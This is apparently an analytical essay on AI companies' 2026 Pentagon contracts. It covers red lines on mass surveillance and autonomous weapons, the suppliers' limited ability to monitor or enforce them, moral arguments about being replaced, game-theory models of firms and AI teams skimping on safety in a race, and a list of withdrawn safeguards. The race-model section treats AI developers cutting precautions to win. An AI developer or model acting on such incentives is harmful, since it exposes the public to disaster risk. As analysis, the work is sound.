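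In contracts, "shall not" normally creates a duty, while "should not" often expresses only a wish. The human oversight condition could also apply to both uses, in which case the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance if somebody suitable supervised it. The Pentagon's weapons directive also uses "appropriate" without defining it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

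The limit on autonomous weapons in Google's contract is worded more broadly than OpenAI's published clauses in one respect, because it mentions target selection. If that wording were binding, it could apply to software that proposes targets for hurried approval.

The two agreements differ most on filters. OpenAI claims that it decides what its filters block, while Google has reportedly promised to change its filters at the customer's request. Google says that giving the Pentagon access to its commercial models, with industry-standard practices and terms, is a "responsible approach to supporting national security". It also says it remains committed to the principle that AI should not be used for either purpose "without appropriate human oversight". On the reported terms, however, Google has kept little power to act on that commitment, even if it is sincere.

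### What Anthropic could see

OpenAI has published its main clauses, but none of the wording of Anthropic's 2025 contract was public when the dispute broke out. Amodei says that the two uses were never "included" in Anthropic's contracts, which does not necessarily mean that the contracts prohibited them. The blogger thezvi, relying partly on private sources, reports in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the prohibitions were explicit.

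The Intercept's records show that all four companies' 2025 contracts mention refining their models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' supposed limits. But an autonomous system is not necessarily a weapon, so the phrase shows only that the contracts covered work close to the red line.

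The court evidence that helped Anthropic against the charge of sabotage also shows its main weakness, which is that it cannot detect a breach of its red lines by watching how the military uses Claude. Nor could it respond to a breach by changing the model on its own. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (AI News, 2026) describes a court statement that updates need the approval of the government and Anthropic's cloud provider. *Anthropic CEO says he's sticking to AI "red lines"* (CBS News) reports that Amodei said in February that the company had no evidence that the military had run into either limit. His statement is only weakly reassuring because Anthropic cannot see the military's requests.

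thezvi's account conflicts with this, because it says that Anthropic had monitoring filters and that its engineers on site could monitor queries. Both accounts could be true if those engineers worked inside the Pentagon's systems under its supervision, while the company had no access from outside. Lin, the California judge, treated the company's evidence as undisputed, so it is safer to rely on the court record.

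The January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro shows what this lack of knowledge can lead to. Two sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the operation (Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026)). The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but that it was unclear how the military had used it. The Journal's sources said an Anthropic employee asked a Palantir counterpart about this after the raid (Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*). Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with industry partners beyond routine technical conversations.

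Nothing in these reports suggests that the raid crossed either red line, since it took place abroad and special operations forces carried it out. But if the Journal's account is right, Anthropic had to ask a business partner how its own product had been used. A senior official told Axios that the question had caused "real concerns" across the department and that the Pentagon would reconsider the partnership. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to ask how their products are used.

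In June, Amodei was asked about the strike on the school in Minab. Manson and Chang report in *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school* that he said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision", and that he thought the military had obeyed this principle. On that view, if the military did use Claude in the strike, it would not have crossed the company's red lines.

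This is consistent with what Anthropic had said before the war. Its limit on weapons never covered systems that suggest targets to people, so Amodei did not change that limit to excuse a customer. But Anthropic has no access to data that would let him confirm that a person made the decision, so he was relying on the Pentagon's word. Michael had wanted that trust from Anthropic in February, when he said, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

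The limit also depends only on whether a person decides, not on how well they do it. US Central Command had struck 13,000 targets in Iran by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" to give operators time to think, according to Axios. Such a rule would be easy to check from computer records, but it would also be easy to meet. Even at the first day's average of one target every 86 seconds, a single officer approving each target in turn could have complied.

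| Limit | What it forbids | What it leaves open | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: surveillance, as amended | Intentional surveillance of "U.S. persons", including with purchased data | Americans' data that turns up in other work; residents who are not "U.S. persons" | The Pentagon; OpenAI's filters and cleared staff, if they recognise it |
| OpenAI: autonomous weapons | Directing a weapon where law or policy requires human control | Weapons that policy allows to act alone; suggesting targets to people | The Pentagon; OpenAI's filters and cleared staff, if they recognise it |
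| OpenAI: high-stakes decisions | Taking over decisions that already require human approval | Decisions that no rule reserves for people | The Pentagon; OpenAI's filters and cleared staff, if they recognise it |
| Google: surveillance and weapons, as reported | Perhaps nothing, if "should not" does not bind | Any lawful use | The Pentagon; what Google can see is not public |
| Anthropic: surveillance | Mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | Monitoring of foreigners; monitoring too limited to count as "mass" | The Pentagon; possibly a contractor such as Palantir |
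| Anthropic: autonomous weapons | Weapons that fire without human involvement | Suggesting targets; approval by a hurried officer | The Pentagon; possibly a contractor such as Palantir |

As written, Anthropic's limits forbid the most, because they apply even to uses the law allows. OpenAI is more likely to notice a breach, if its description of its controls is accurate.

### What a supplier can do about a breach

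OpenAI says that if the government broke its contract, "we could terminate it", though it does not expect this to happen. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls this an enforcement paradox. She argues that only the freedom to walk away could force the government to keep its word, and that Anthropic had also assumed it had that freedom. Her argument slightly understates OpenAI's leverage, because the company could also block a forbidden use with its filters. But if the Pentagon demanded that OpenAI remove a filter, the company would again have to choose between agreeing and leaving.

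Terminating a contract cannot prevent the breach that prompts it, and is so drastic that a supplier would be unlikely to do it over a minor breach. A company that found a single improper search of Americans' data would have to overlook it, complain, or withdraw a system that thousands of people might be using for legitimate work. Leaving has also become more expensive, because the government's measures against Anthropic threatened to cost the company far more than its Pentagon contract was worth.

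The courts would be slow to help. Tillipman explains that under ordinary federal procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. The Pentagon made its 2025 awards to the four AI companies under a more flexible kind of contract, called an "other transaction", which is exempt from those rules and gives the parties only the remedies they negotiated. The Intercept's records suggest that the February deal amended OpenAI's 2025 agreement, so the company's remedies probably depend on clauses the public has not seen.

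The government may also refuse to let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic has shown more willingness than its rivals to lose a contract over a limit, although it did so by rejecting new terms, not in response to a breach. After the break, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, and Axios reported two months later, at the end of April, that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models. Amodei had offered continued access, so the government did not have to force the company to provide it.

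Smaller remedies would be easier to use. A contract could let the supplier suspend one project, require the Pentagon to report breaches, or let an inspector general see records of how staff use the model. The inspector could check whether analysts were searching Americans' data, and this would answer much of Michael's objection because the company would have no say over operations. OpenAI says the Pentagon plans a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy, but OpenAI has not said that the group could inspect anything.

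## What refusal achieves when another company will sign

People who take on military work often say, "If we don't, someone less careful will." They are predicting that someone else will do the job and do it worse. Philosophers disagree about whether these predictions, even if correct, justify doing something that would otherwise be wrong.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams discussed this defence in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), which attacks the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. He imagined George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find work. George's wife supports the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the laboratory will carry on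 without George, and that if he refuses, the post will go to a rival without such scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

If only consequences count, George should take the job, because his family gains and the weapons develop more slowly. Williams disagreed, and his objection was about integrity. In his sense, people act with integrity when they act from the commitments on which they build their lives. Requiring George to give up his opposition because a rival is zealous cuts him off from his own convictions. Judging only by consequences also implies that George is as responsible for what the rival would do as for what he does himself, which Williams denied.

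Williams thought that other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion case, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free the other nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. Someone injured by the rival's weapons could also complain that George had put his principles before other people's safety.

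Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's demand, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Both the statement and the offer resemble George's position more than a calculation of consequences. A company trying to prevent a use would have little reason to help its replacement start sooner, but the offer is consistent with only wanting no part in the use. A smooth handover also protects troops who rely on the product. The comparison with George is imperfect because a company's owners, managers and staff may not share the same commitments.

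### Harms that many people cause together

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do the job from the excuse that one person's share is too small to matter. He answered the second with a story about 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people each have 100 beans for lunch. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the next, each takes one bean from every plate, so the villagers still go hungry, but none could notice any one bandit's theft. Glover argued that a harm too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable one, so each bandit is still responsible for a whole lunch.

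A company might excuse relaxing its usage policy by saying that this changes little because most of its rivals have relaxed theirs. Each company's change may add little to what a customer can do, but together the changes can leave no supplier that limits how the customer uses AI.

Glover took more seriously the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, because refusing prevents nothing if that is true. But he thought people used it too readily, since they often don't know that someone else would certainly replace them, and taking part can make it easier for the next person to join. He contrasted this concern for results with Alexander Solzhenitsyn's principle that a lie may come into the world, but not through me.

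Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes the victim worse off, since he would have died anyway, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own.

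By this reasoning, neither of two companies that supply the same harmful project can use the other as an excuse. The reasoning applies less directly to George, because if he takes the post, his rival never works in the laboratory and their actions do not combine. It also assumes that the joint result is harmful, which a supplier will reject if it believes military AI saves more lives than it takes.

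### Calculating the effect of a replacement

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project causes 10 units of harm if a careful supplier takes part, 12 if another company replaces it, and none if nobody supplies the system. If the careful supplier refuses, the expected harm is 12 multiplied by the chance of replacement, which is 6 units if the chance is 50% and 11.4 if it is 95%. Refusing lowers expected harm only if the chance of replacement is below 10/12, or about 83%.

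Small changes to the example move this threshold a long way:

| Version of the invented example | Total harm if a replacement takes over | Refusing lowers expected harm if the chance of replacement is |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | Below 83% |
| The replacement is just as careful | 10 | Below 100% |
| The replacement is much less careful | 20 | Below 50% |
| The replacement starts 6 months late on a 24-month project | 9 | Any figure, even 100% |
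| Refusing encourages another company to keep a limit, which prevents 1 unit elsewhere | 11 | Below 92% |
| Punishment for refusing frightens another company into dropping a limit, which adds 1 unit elsewhere | 13 | Below 75% |

Refusing a contract can make things worse only if the company that signs instead is less careful. A company that defends signing on the grounds that a rival would sign instead should therefore be able to say what that rival would do worse.

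The effect of delay depends on what the military does in the meantime. The table assumes that it has no system for six months and that harm accumulates evenly. If the military instead keeps using the careful supplier's product until the replacement is ready, the total is 11.5 units, and refusing no longer helps when replacement is certain. If a system saves more lives than it takes, going without it also causes harm.

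If the substitute is less capable, refusal could lead to more harm or less. The substitute may make more mistakes, but it may also be worse at the task the first supplier objected to. For example, a model that is poor at combining records would not work well for mass surveillance.

The figure of 10 is right only if the careful supplier stays careful after it signs. The Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic give up its two red lines, so by signing, the company would have given up some of the care that made it preferable. If signing on those terms led to 11.5 units of harm, refusing would lower expected harm as long as the chance of another company replacing it was below 96%. OpenAI also wrote some limits into its contract, though probably weaker ones, so it is harder still to say how much worse the replacement was.

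### How quickly others took Claude's place

Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* that Anthropic had declined requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies because it would not allow uses such as surveillance of US citizens. Officials told him that in some cases Claude was the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have stopped or slowed some surveillance, although the agencies may have found another way to do it.

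By the following February the Pentagon had a willing replacement for Anthropic. On 27 February Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The two had probably been talking for some time, since The Intercept's records include a related document that both signed on 6 February. The Pentagon may have pressed Anthropic harder because it knew another company was available.

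Replacing the software took much longer. A memorandum of 6 March gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical national security work with no viable alternative. In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

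Ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures moved faster. Within days of the ban, they had cut back their use of Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. They chose a strict reading of the ban to protect their contracts.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (War Department, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The list covered xAI because SpaceX had absorbed it (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). But a Pentagon official said some of the companies had no formal contract yet (Los Angeles Times, *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). In early June the Pentagon was still testing models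 from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times (*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

On 10 September, Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had switched "months ago". On 5 October the Pentagon said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was more than seven months after Hegseth's order and over five weeks past his six-month deadline.

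Even that date is uncertain. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, cites several people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. They also said analysts had used it through Maven, but it is not clear how recently, so Michael may still have been right about when Maven switched. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not doing so for "war activities", for its supply chain or for things Anthropic refuses to do (Freedom Bunker). That answer is narrower than the October statement and does not rule out other uses.

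Part of the delay came from how deeply the military had built Claude into its other software. *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's coding tool. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug and play".

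There is little independent evidence on whether the substitutes were better or worse than Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had led the campaign to replace Claude. A former senior official told the BBC of concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home equalled four hours on government systems, but mostly blamed the government's setup, which did not allow AI agents or give the tool access to email. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the models.

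The record supports the claim that another company would sign, at least by February 2026, but it also shows that finding a willing company is not the same as replacing a working system. Replacement may be harder for some tasks than for others. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026), Michael called Anthropic's cyber model Mythos a "separate national security moment". A source told the BBC that Pentagon staff had used Mythos models throughout the dispute.

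The Pentagon kept using Claude during the long changeover, so Anthropic's refusal did not have the effect of the six-month delay in the invented example. The changeover could have postponed the two forbidden uses if the Pentagon respected Anthropic's limits until the replacements were ready, but Anthropic had no way to check whether it did.

### If every company had refused

Nobody can know what the Pentagon would have done if every capable company had insisted on Anthropic's two limits. It might have accepted them, especially with a war about to start and no other model on its classified networks. It later accepted OpenAI's added wording on surveillance, which shows that it was willing to make small concessions. It might instead have used the Defense Production Act, or run openly published models, which it could use without a supplier's permission.

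The two harm figures in the calculation are also missing from the public record, because the relevant work is classified. No public evidence establishes whether the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass domestic surveillance or to control a fully autonomous weapon. Replacement was likely, but its effect on the amount of harm is unknown.

The companies themselves also partly created the chance of replacement. OpenAI could have said that xAI or Google would sign if it did not, and each of them could have said the same about OpenAI. If every company reasons this way, all of them may support a use that each thinks is wrong, and each will be right that its own refusal would have changed little. Eight companies now have agreements for the same networks, so the case is more like Parfit's two shooters than George's single post. The comparison applies only to harmful uses, and Oracle's cloud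 services may contribute much less to those than a model that selects targets.

Anthropic's refusal may also have made the next refusal less effective. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake even without a dispute, and that the department's priority was now to have several. He is right that this was a military risk, but a company that objects to a use in 2027 will probably be easier to replace than Anthropic was, because its competitors' models will already be installed.

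Refusal sets a mixed example for other companies. Harris and Cho report that the government's measures made contractors cautious and were followed by a surge in public use of Claude. This suggests that refusing can attract customers, but also that other suppliers noticed the punishment. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, or that either has changed another company's limits.

### Does staying in give a supplier influence?

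Suppliers also defend military contracts by saying they can do more good from inside. OpenAI is the best test of this claim because it signed while saying it shared Anthropic's main concerns. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks*, it negotiated the right to build its own technical safeguards. It obtained the added wording on surveillance days later. These are real concessions, although their practical effect is uncertain.

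Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and to move away from legal and governmental action towards "reasonable agreements", according to NDTV Profit's *Pentagon Taps OpenAI After Kicking Off Anthropic From US Defence Systems* (2026). Within a week, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Google's reported terms give it less control over its filters than OpenAI claims to have. Michael told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" with each company, which suggests that the Pentagon preferred separate agreements to a common standard. OpenAI seems to have influenced its own contract but not the wider dispute.

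Even OpenAI's success in winning added wording may not have come mainly from working with the Pentagon. OpenAI won the wording after a public backlash, when the Pentagon had just announced that it would remove the only model on its classified systems and needed a replacement. Anthropic's refusal had probably helped to create both conditions. If so, OpenAI's bargaining strength came partly from that refusal, and a supplier that signs without those conditions should expect to win less.

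Anthropic had also been an insider, supplying the government since 2024. It kept its two exceptions in its Pentagon contract until the department adopted the "any lawful use" policy. Its early entry therefore gave its limits some influence for a time, but did not protect them once the department no longer wanted them.

The claims "someone else would do it" and "we have influence" are in tension. If the Pentagon can replace a supplier quickly and cheaply, it has little reason to give way on a use it considers important. A supplier that would be slow and costly to replace has influence, but its refusal would also have an effect. The two claims are most compatible when the Pentagon doesn't much mind losing the decision, such as the wording of a filter's warning or which tests to run first. A company can improve many such details without being able to protect a red line.

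Leaving did not end Anthropic's access to the government. In March the company and the Pentagon discussed how it might still work with the military without dismantling its safeguards. In the week before the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude, Trump met Amodei twice and then praised him in public. Anthropic probably owes this access more to the strength of its models than to its principles, and the access has not changed the Pentagon's position. On 19 October, Stan (2026) reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael had said Anthropic's return was not being considered.

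## How competition weakens safeguards

A supplier that keeps its safeguards can lose work to a rival that drops them. If two companies each expect the other to drop its safeguards, both may do so even though both would have preferred to keep them. Whether this happens depends on what a company gains by keeping its safeguards and how the customer treats a company that is the only one to keep them.

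### Two suppliers and one customer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally good companies compete for a military customer's business, worth 10. The customer prefers suppliers without limits. If one company drops its limits and the other keeps them, the one that drops them wins all the business and gains 10. If both make the same choice, they split the business and gain 5 each. A company that keeps its limits also gains trust worth t from other customers and potential hires, whether or not it wins any of the business.

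| What one company gains if | t = 3 | t = 6 | t = 6, with a penalty of 4 on a lone holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their limits | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| It keeps its limits and the other drops them | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| It drops its limits and the other keeps them | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both drop their limits | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With t = 3, a company gains more by dropping the limits whatever the other company does (10 against 8 if the other keeps them, 5 against 3 if it drops them). Both companies therefore drop them and gain 5 each, though each would have gained 8 if both had kept them. The two countries that rush their tests to stay ahead of each other face the same problem, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Dropping the limits always brings a company 5 more of the business, so a company does better by keeping them when t is above 5. With t = 6, for example, competition does no damage.

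The penalty makes each company want to do whatever the other does. The situation is now stable if both keep their limits or both drop them, since neither company gains by changing course alone. A company should keep its limits only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to do the same. The customer may therefore never have to impose the penalty, because the threat alone can make each company doubt that the other will keep its limits.

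All of this assumes that the customer still buys when both companies keep their limits. If the customer would rather not buy, companies that both keep their limits gain only trust. With t = 6 and no penalty, the stable result is then that one company signs and the other refuses. That is roughly what happened in February 2026, although OpenAI signed with some limits of its own. With the penalty, both companies would drop their limits.

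### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety. The model works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
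2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

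In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of the n teams cuts its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s times e, so the expected gain is the size of the cut times se/µ. The extra risk matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is the size of the cut divided by n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). If µ is at least en, they take every precaution.

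Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with µ, because skimping brings little advantage when capability decides most of the race. The formulas for all three of the paper's information settings give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
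| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model of an AI race, the outcome is, surprisingly, safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses its safety level according to its lead over the second team, so a close race is more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. The winner of a larger field is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

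In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), laboratories that immediately publish all their findings slow down to the pace they would choose jointly. This looks like the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion about information, but the two results are compatible. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model can see a rival's capability but cannot use it, whereas Gan's laboratories all work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead.

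Military supply differs from the 2013 race model in ways that could either weaken or strengthen the incentive to skimp on safety. The winner in the model takes everything, but the Pentagon spread its classified work among eight companies, so a supplier loses less by being slightly behind. A disaster in the model is equally bad for every team, whereas a strike on the wrong building mainly hurts people with no connection to the supplier. A supplier that thinks only of its own interests therefore has less reason to prevent one. In the model, skimping on safety also helps a team finish sooner, but it may not help a supplier whose product fails and has to be withdrawn.

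There is some evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played as companies in online pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. The player ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback grew with the share of rounds played unsafely, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

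The two researchers predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and that each person's attitude to risk would matter, but neither prediction held. When they explored the data, they found that players followed their opponents. For someone who had just played safely in a level race, the odds of an unsafe choice almost doubled if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often than those ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

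These findings support the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads from one competitor to another. They are weak evidence that competition causes unsafe behaviour, because everyone in the experiment had a rival. The unsafe choice also earned more in every round, and two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so many people would probably have chosen it even without a race.

### How a danger signal becomes routine

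Neither model explains how people inside an organisation become comfortable with less safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in the space shuttle Challenger disaster. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. In the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against flying below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

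Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In an interview with Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, she called this a "tremendous mistake", because the actions she had taken for violations were consistent with NASA's rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how the trouble had started years earlier. Engineers could not observe the O-ring seals in flight, so they inspected them when the shuttle returned. When they found a problem, they worked out a fix, such as adding heat-resistant putty. The shuttle flew and returned again, and NASA came to treat the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. By the night of the launch, the engineers who objected did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe.

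Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept something that an outsider would see as a clear departure from safe practice. A run of successes makes this easy, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. For example, if a fault destroys one flight in 20 on average, there is still a 36% chance of 20 safe flights in a row.

Her account is a reason to be wary of the argument that military systems improve through use. NASA's engineers also learned from flights, partly because no test could reproduce all the forces on a shuttle. They found damage and repaired it, and the repeated repairs helped convince them that they had it under control. A headquarters that has approved thousands of a model's suggestions could make the same mistake more easily, because it may never learn of a mistaken strike, whereas NASA could not overlook a shuttle failure.

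The comparison with a supplier's limits is looser, because NASA kept following its rules while its idea of acceptable damage shifted, whereas OpenAI deliberately rewrote its rules. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it replaced that ban with one on developing or using weapons. The company's Pentagon contract of February 2026 restricts autonomous weapons only where law or policy already requires human control. Each change looks modest compared with the previous one, but the first and last positions are very far apart.

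Schedule pressure was enough to weaken safeguards at NASA, even though it had no rival bidder waiting to launch its crews. This is a reason not to blame competition for every lost safeguard.

### The safeguards withdrawn since 2024

The main changes, with the reasons each body gave, are these:

- January 2024, OpenAI. The company removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses without announcing it, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. A spokesman first said that the aim was a set of principles that people could remember and apply easily. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for a Pentagon research agency.
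- November 2024, Meta. The company opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, argued as Meta's president of global affairs that this would help American security and that American open models should prevail over Chinese ones. He did not mention that Meta was making an exception to its own policy, which, according to Deccan Herald, forbade "military, warfare, nuclear industries" and other uses.
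- November 2024, Anthropic. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported that Anthropic had changed its stance too, and would offer Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies.
- February 2025, Google. The company deleted a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, reported. It had adopted the pledge in 2018 after staff protests. The new text promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, cited a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune (2025) quotes the phrase). They also wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018, a point recorded in The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons*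 (2025).
- 2025, the Pentagon. Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees operational testing by about half, saying that this would remove duplication and save money. The department also moved to close the offices it had set up to reduce civilian harm, in keeping with his repeated call for the armed forces to concentrate on lethality.
- By February 2026, Google and xAI. Both accepted "all lawful use" terms for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, and removed some restrictions from the models themselves. This comes from unnamed sources in Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*. Neither company had commented when the article appeared. OpenAI accepted the same terms but supplied the ordinary ChatGPT with its usual guardrails.
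- February 2026, Anthropic. A rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main set of safety commitments, took effect on 24 February. It dropped a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported that the aim was to avoid slowing development.

The last change, which dropped the pause pledge, took effect on the day Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders about the two red lines. The meeting is unlikely to have caused the change, because a company needs more than a day to rewrite such a document. But Anthropic gave up the pledge in the same week that it refused to give up the red lines. The pledge restricted Anthropic's own development, so keeping it could have meant falling behind OpenAI and Google everywhere, while the red lines restricted only two uses by one customer.

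The Meta entry probably changed less in practice than it seems to. Anyone can download and copy the Llama models, so Meta already had little power to stop an army from using them.

### Competition, pressure or a change of mind

The order of events is consistent with companies following one another. OpenAI moved first, Meta and Anthropic followed within a year, and Google came three months after them. But the order would be the same if all four were responding separately to something else, such as better models, the war in Ukraine or demand from a well-funded customer.

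The companies' own explanations often mention competition, but mostly between countries. Clegg wrote about China, and Google's executives about a "complex geopolitical landscape". Few companies will say publicly that they dropped a safeguard to avoid losing business to another American firm, but two pieces of evidence come close. Albergotti cites one person familiar with the discussions who said some OpenAI employees thought it important to supply the military so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage. Anthropic included its competitors in its condition for pausing. The second piece of evidence is much stronger because it is part of the company's policy, not a report of what some staff thought.

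Government pressure explains the changes of 2026 better than the earlier ones. In January 2026, Hegseth issued an "any lawful use" order, which the Department of War gave officials 180 days to carry out. After that, a company that wanted Pentagon work had to accept the wording or win an exception. No such order existed in January 2024, when an interested customer gave OpenAI more of an opportunity than a threat.

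Pressure from the customer and competition between suppliers also strengthen each other. A customer can credibly threaten to replace a supplier only if another is willing to work without the disputed limits, and suppliers compete by loosening limits only if the customer wants them gone. It therefore makes little sense to attribute each withdrawn safeguard to a single cause.

People may also have changed their minds for good reasons. Google's executives could fairly argue that a pledge from 2018 suited AI better when it was a research topic than now that billions of people use it. Many people who opposed all military work before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 have since come to think that democracies need better weapons. But a company that sincerely changed its view would normally have no reason to hide it, and some of these companies were not very open. OpenAI did not announce its change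 and at first talked about readability. Senator Markey's office published a letter complaining that Google's post came no closer to mentioning the dropped commitments than a vague phrase about pursuing AI "responsibly".

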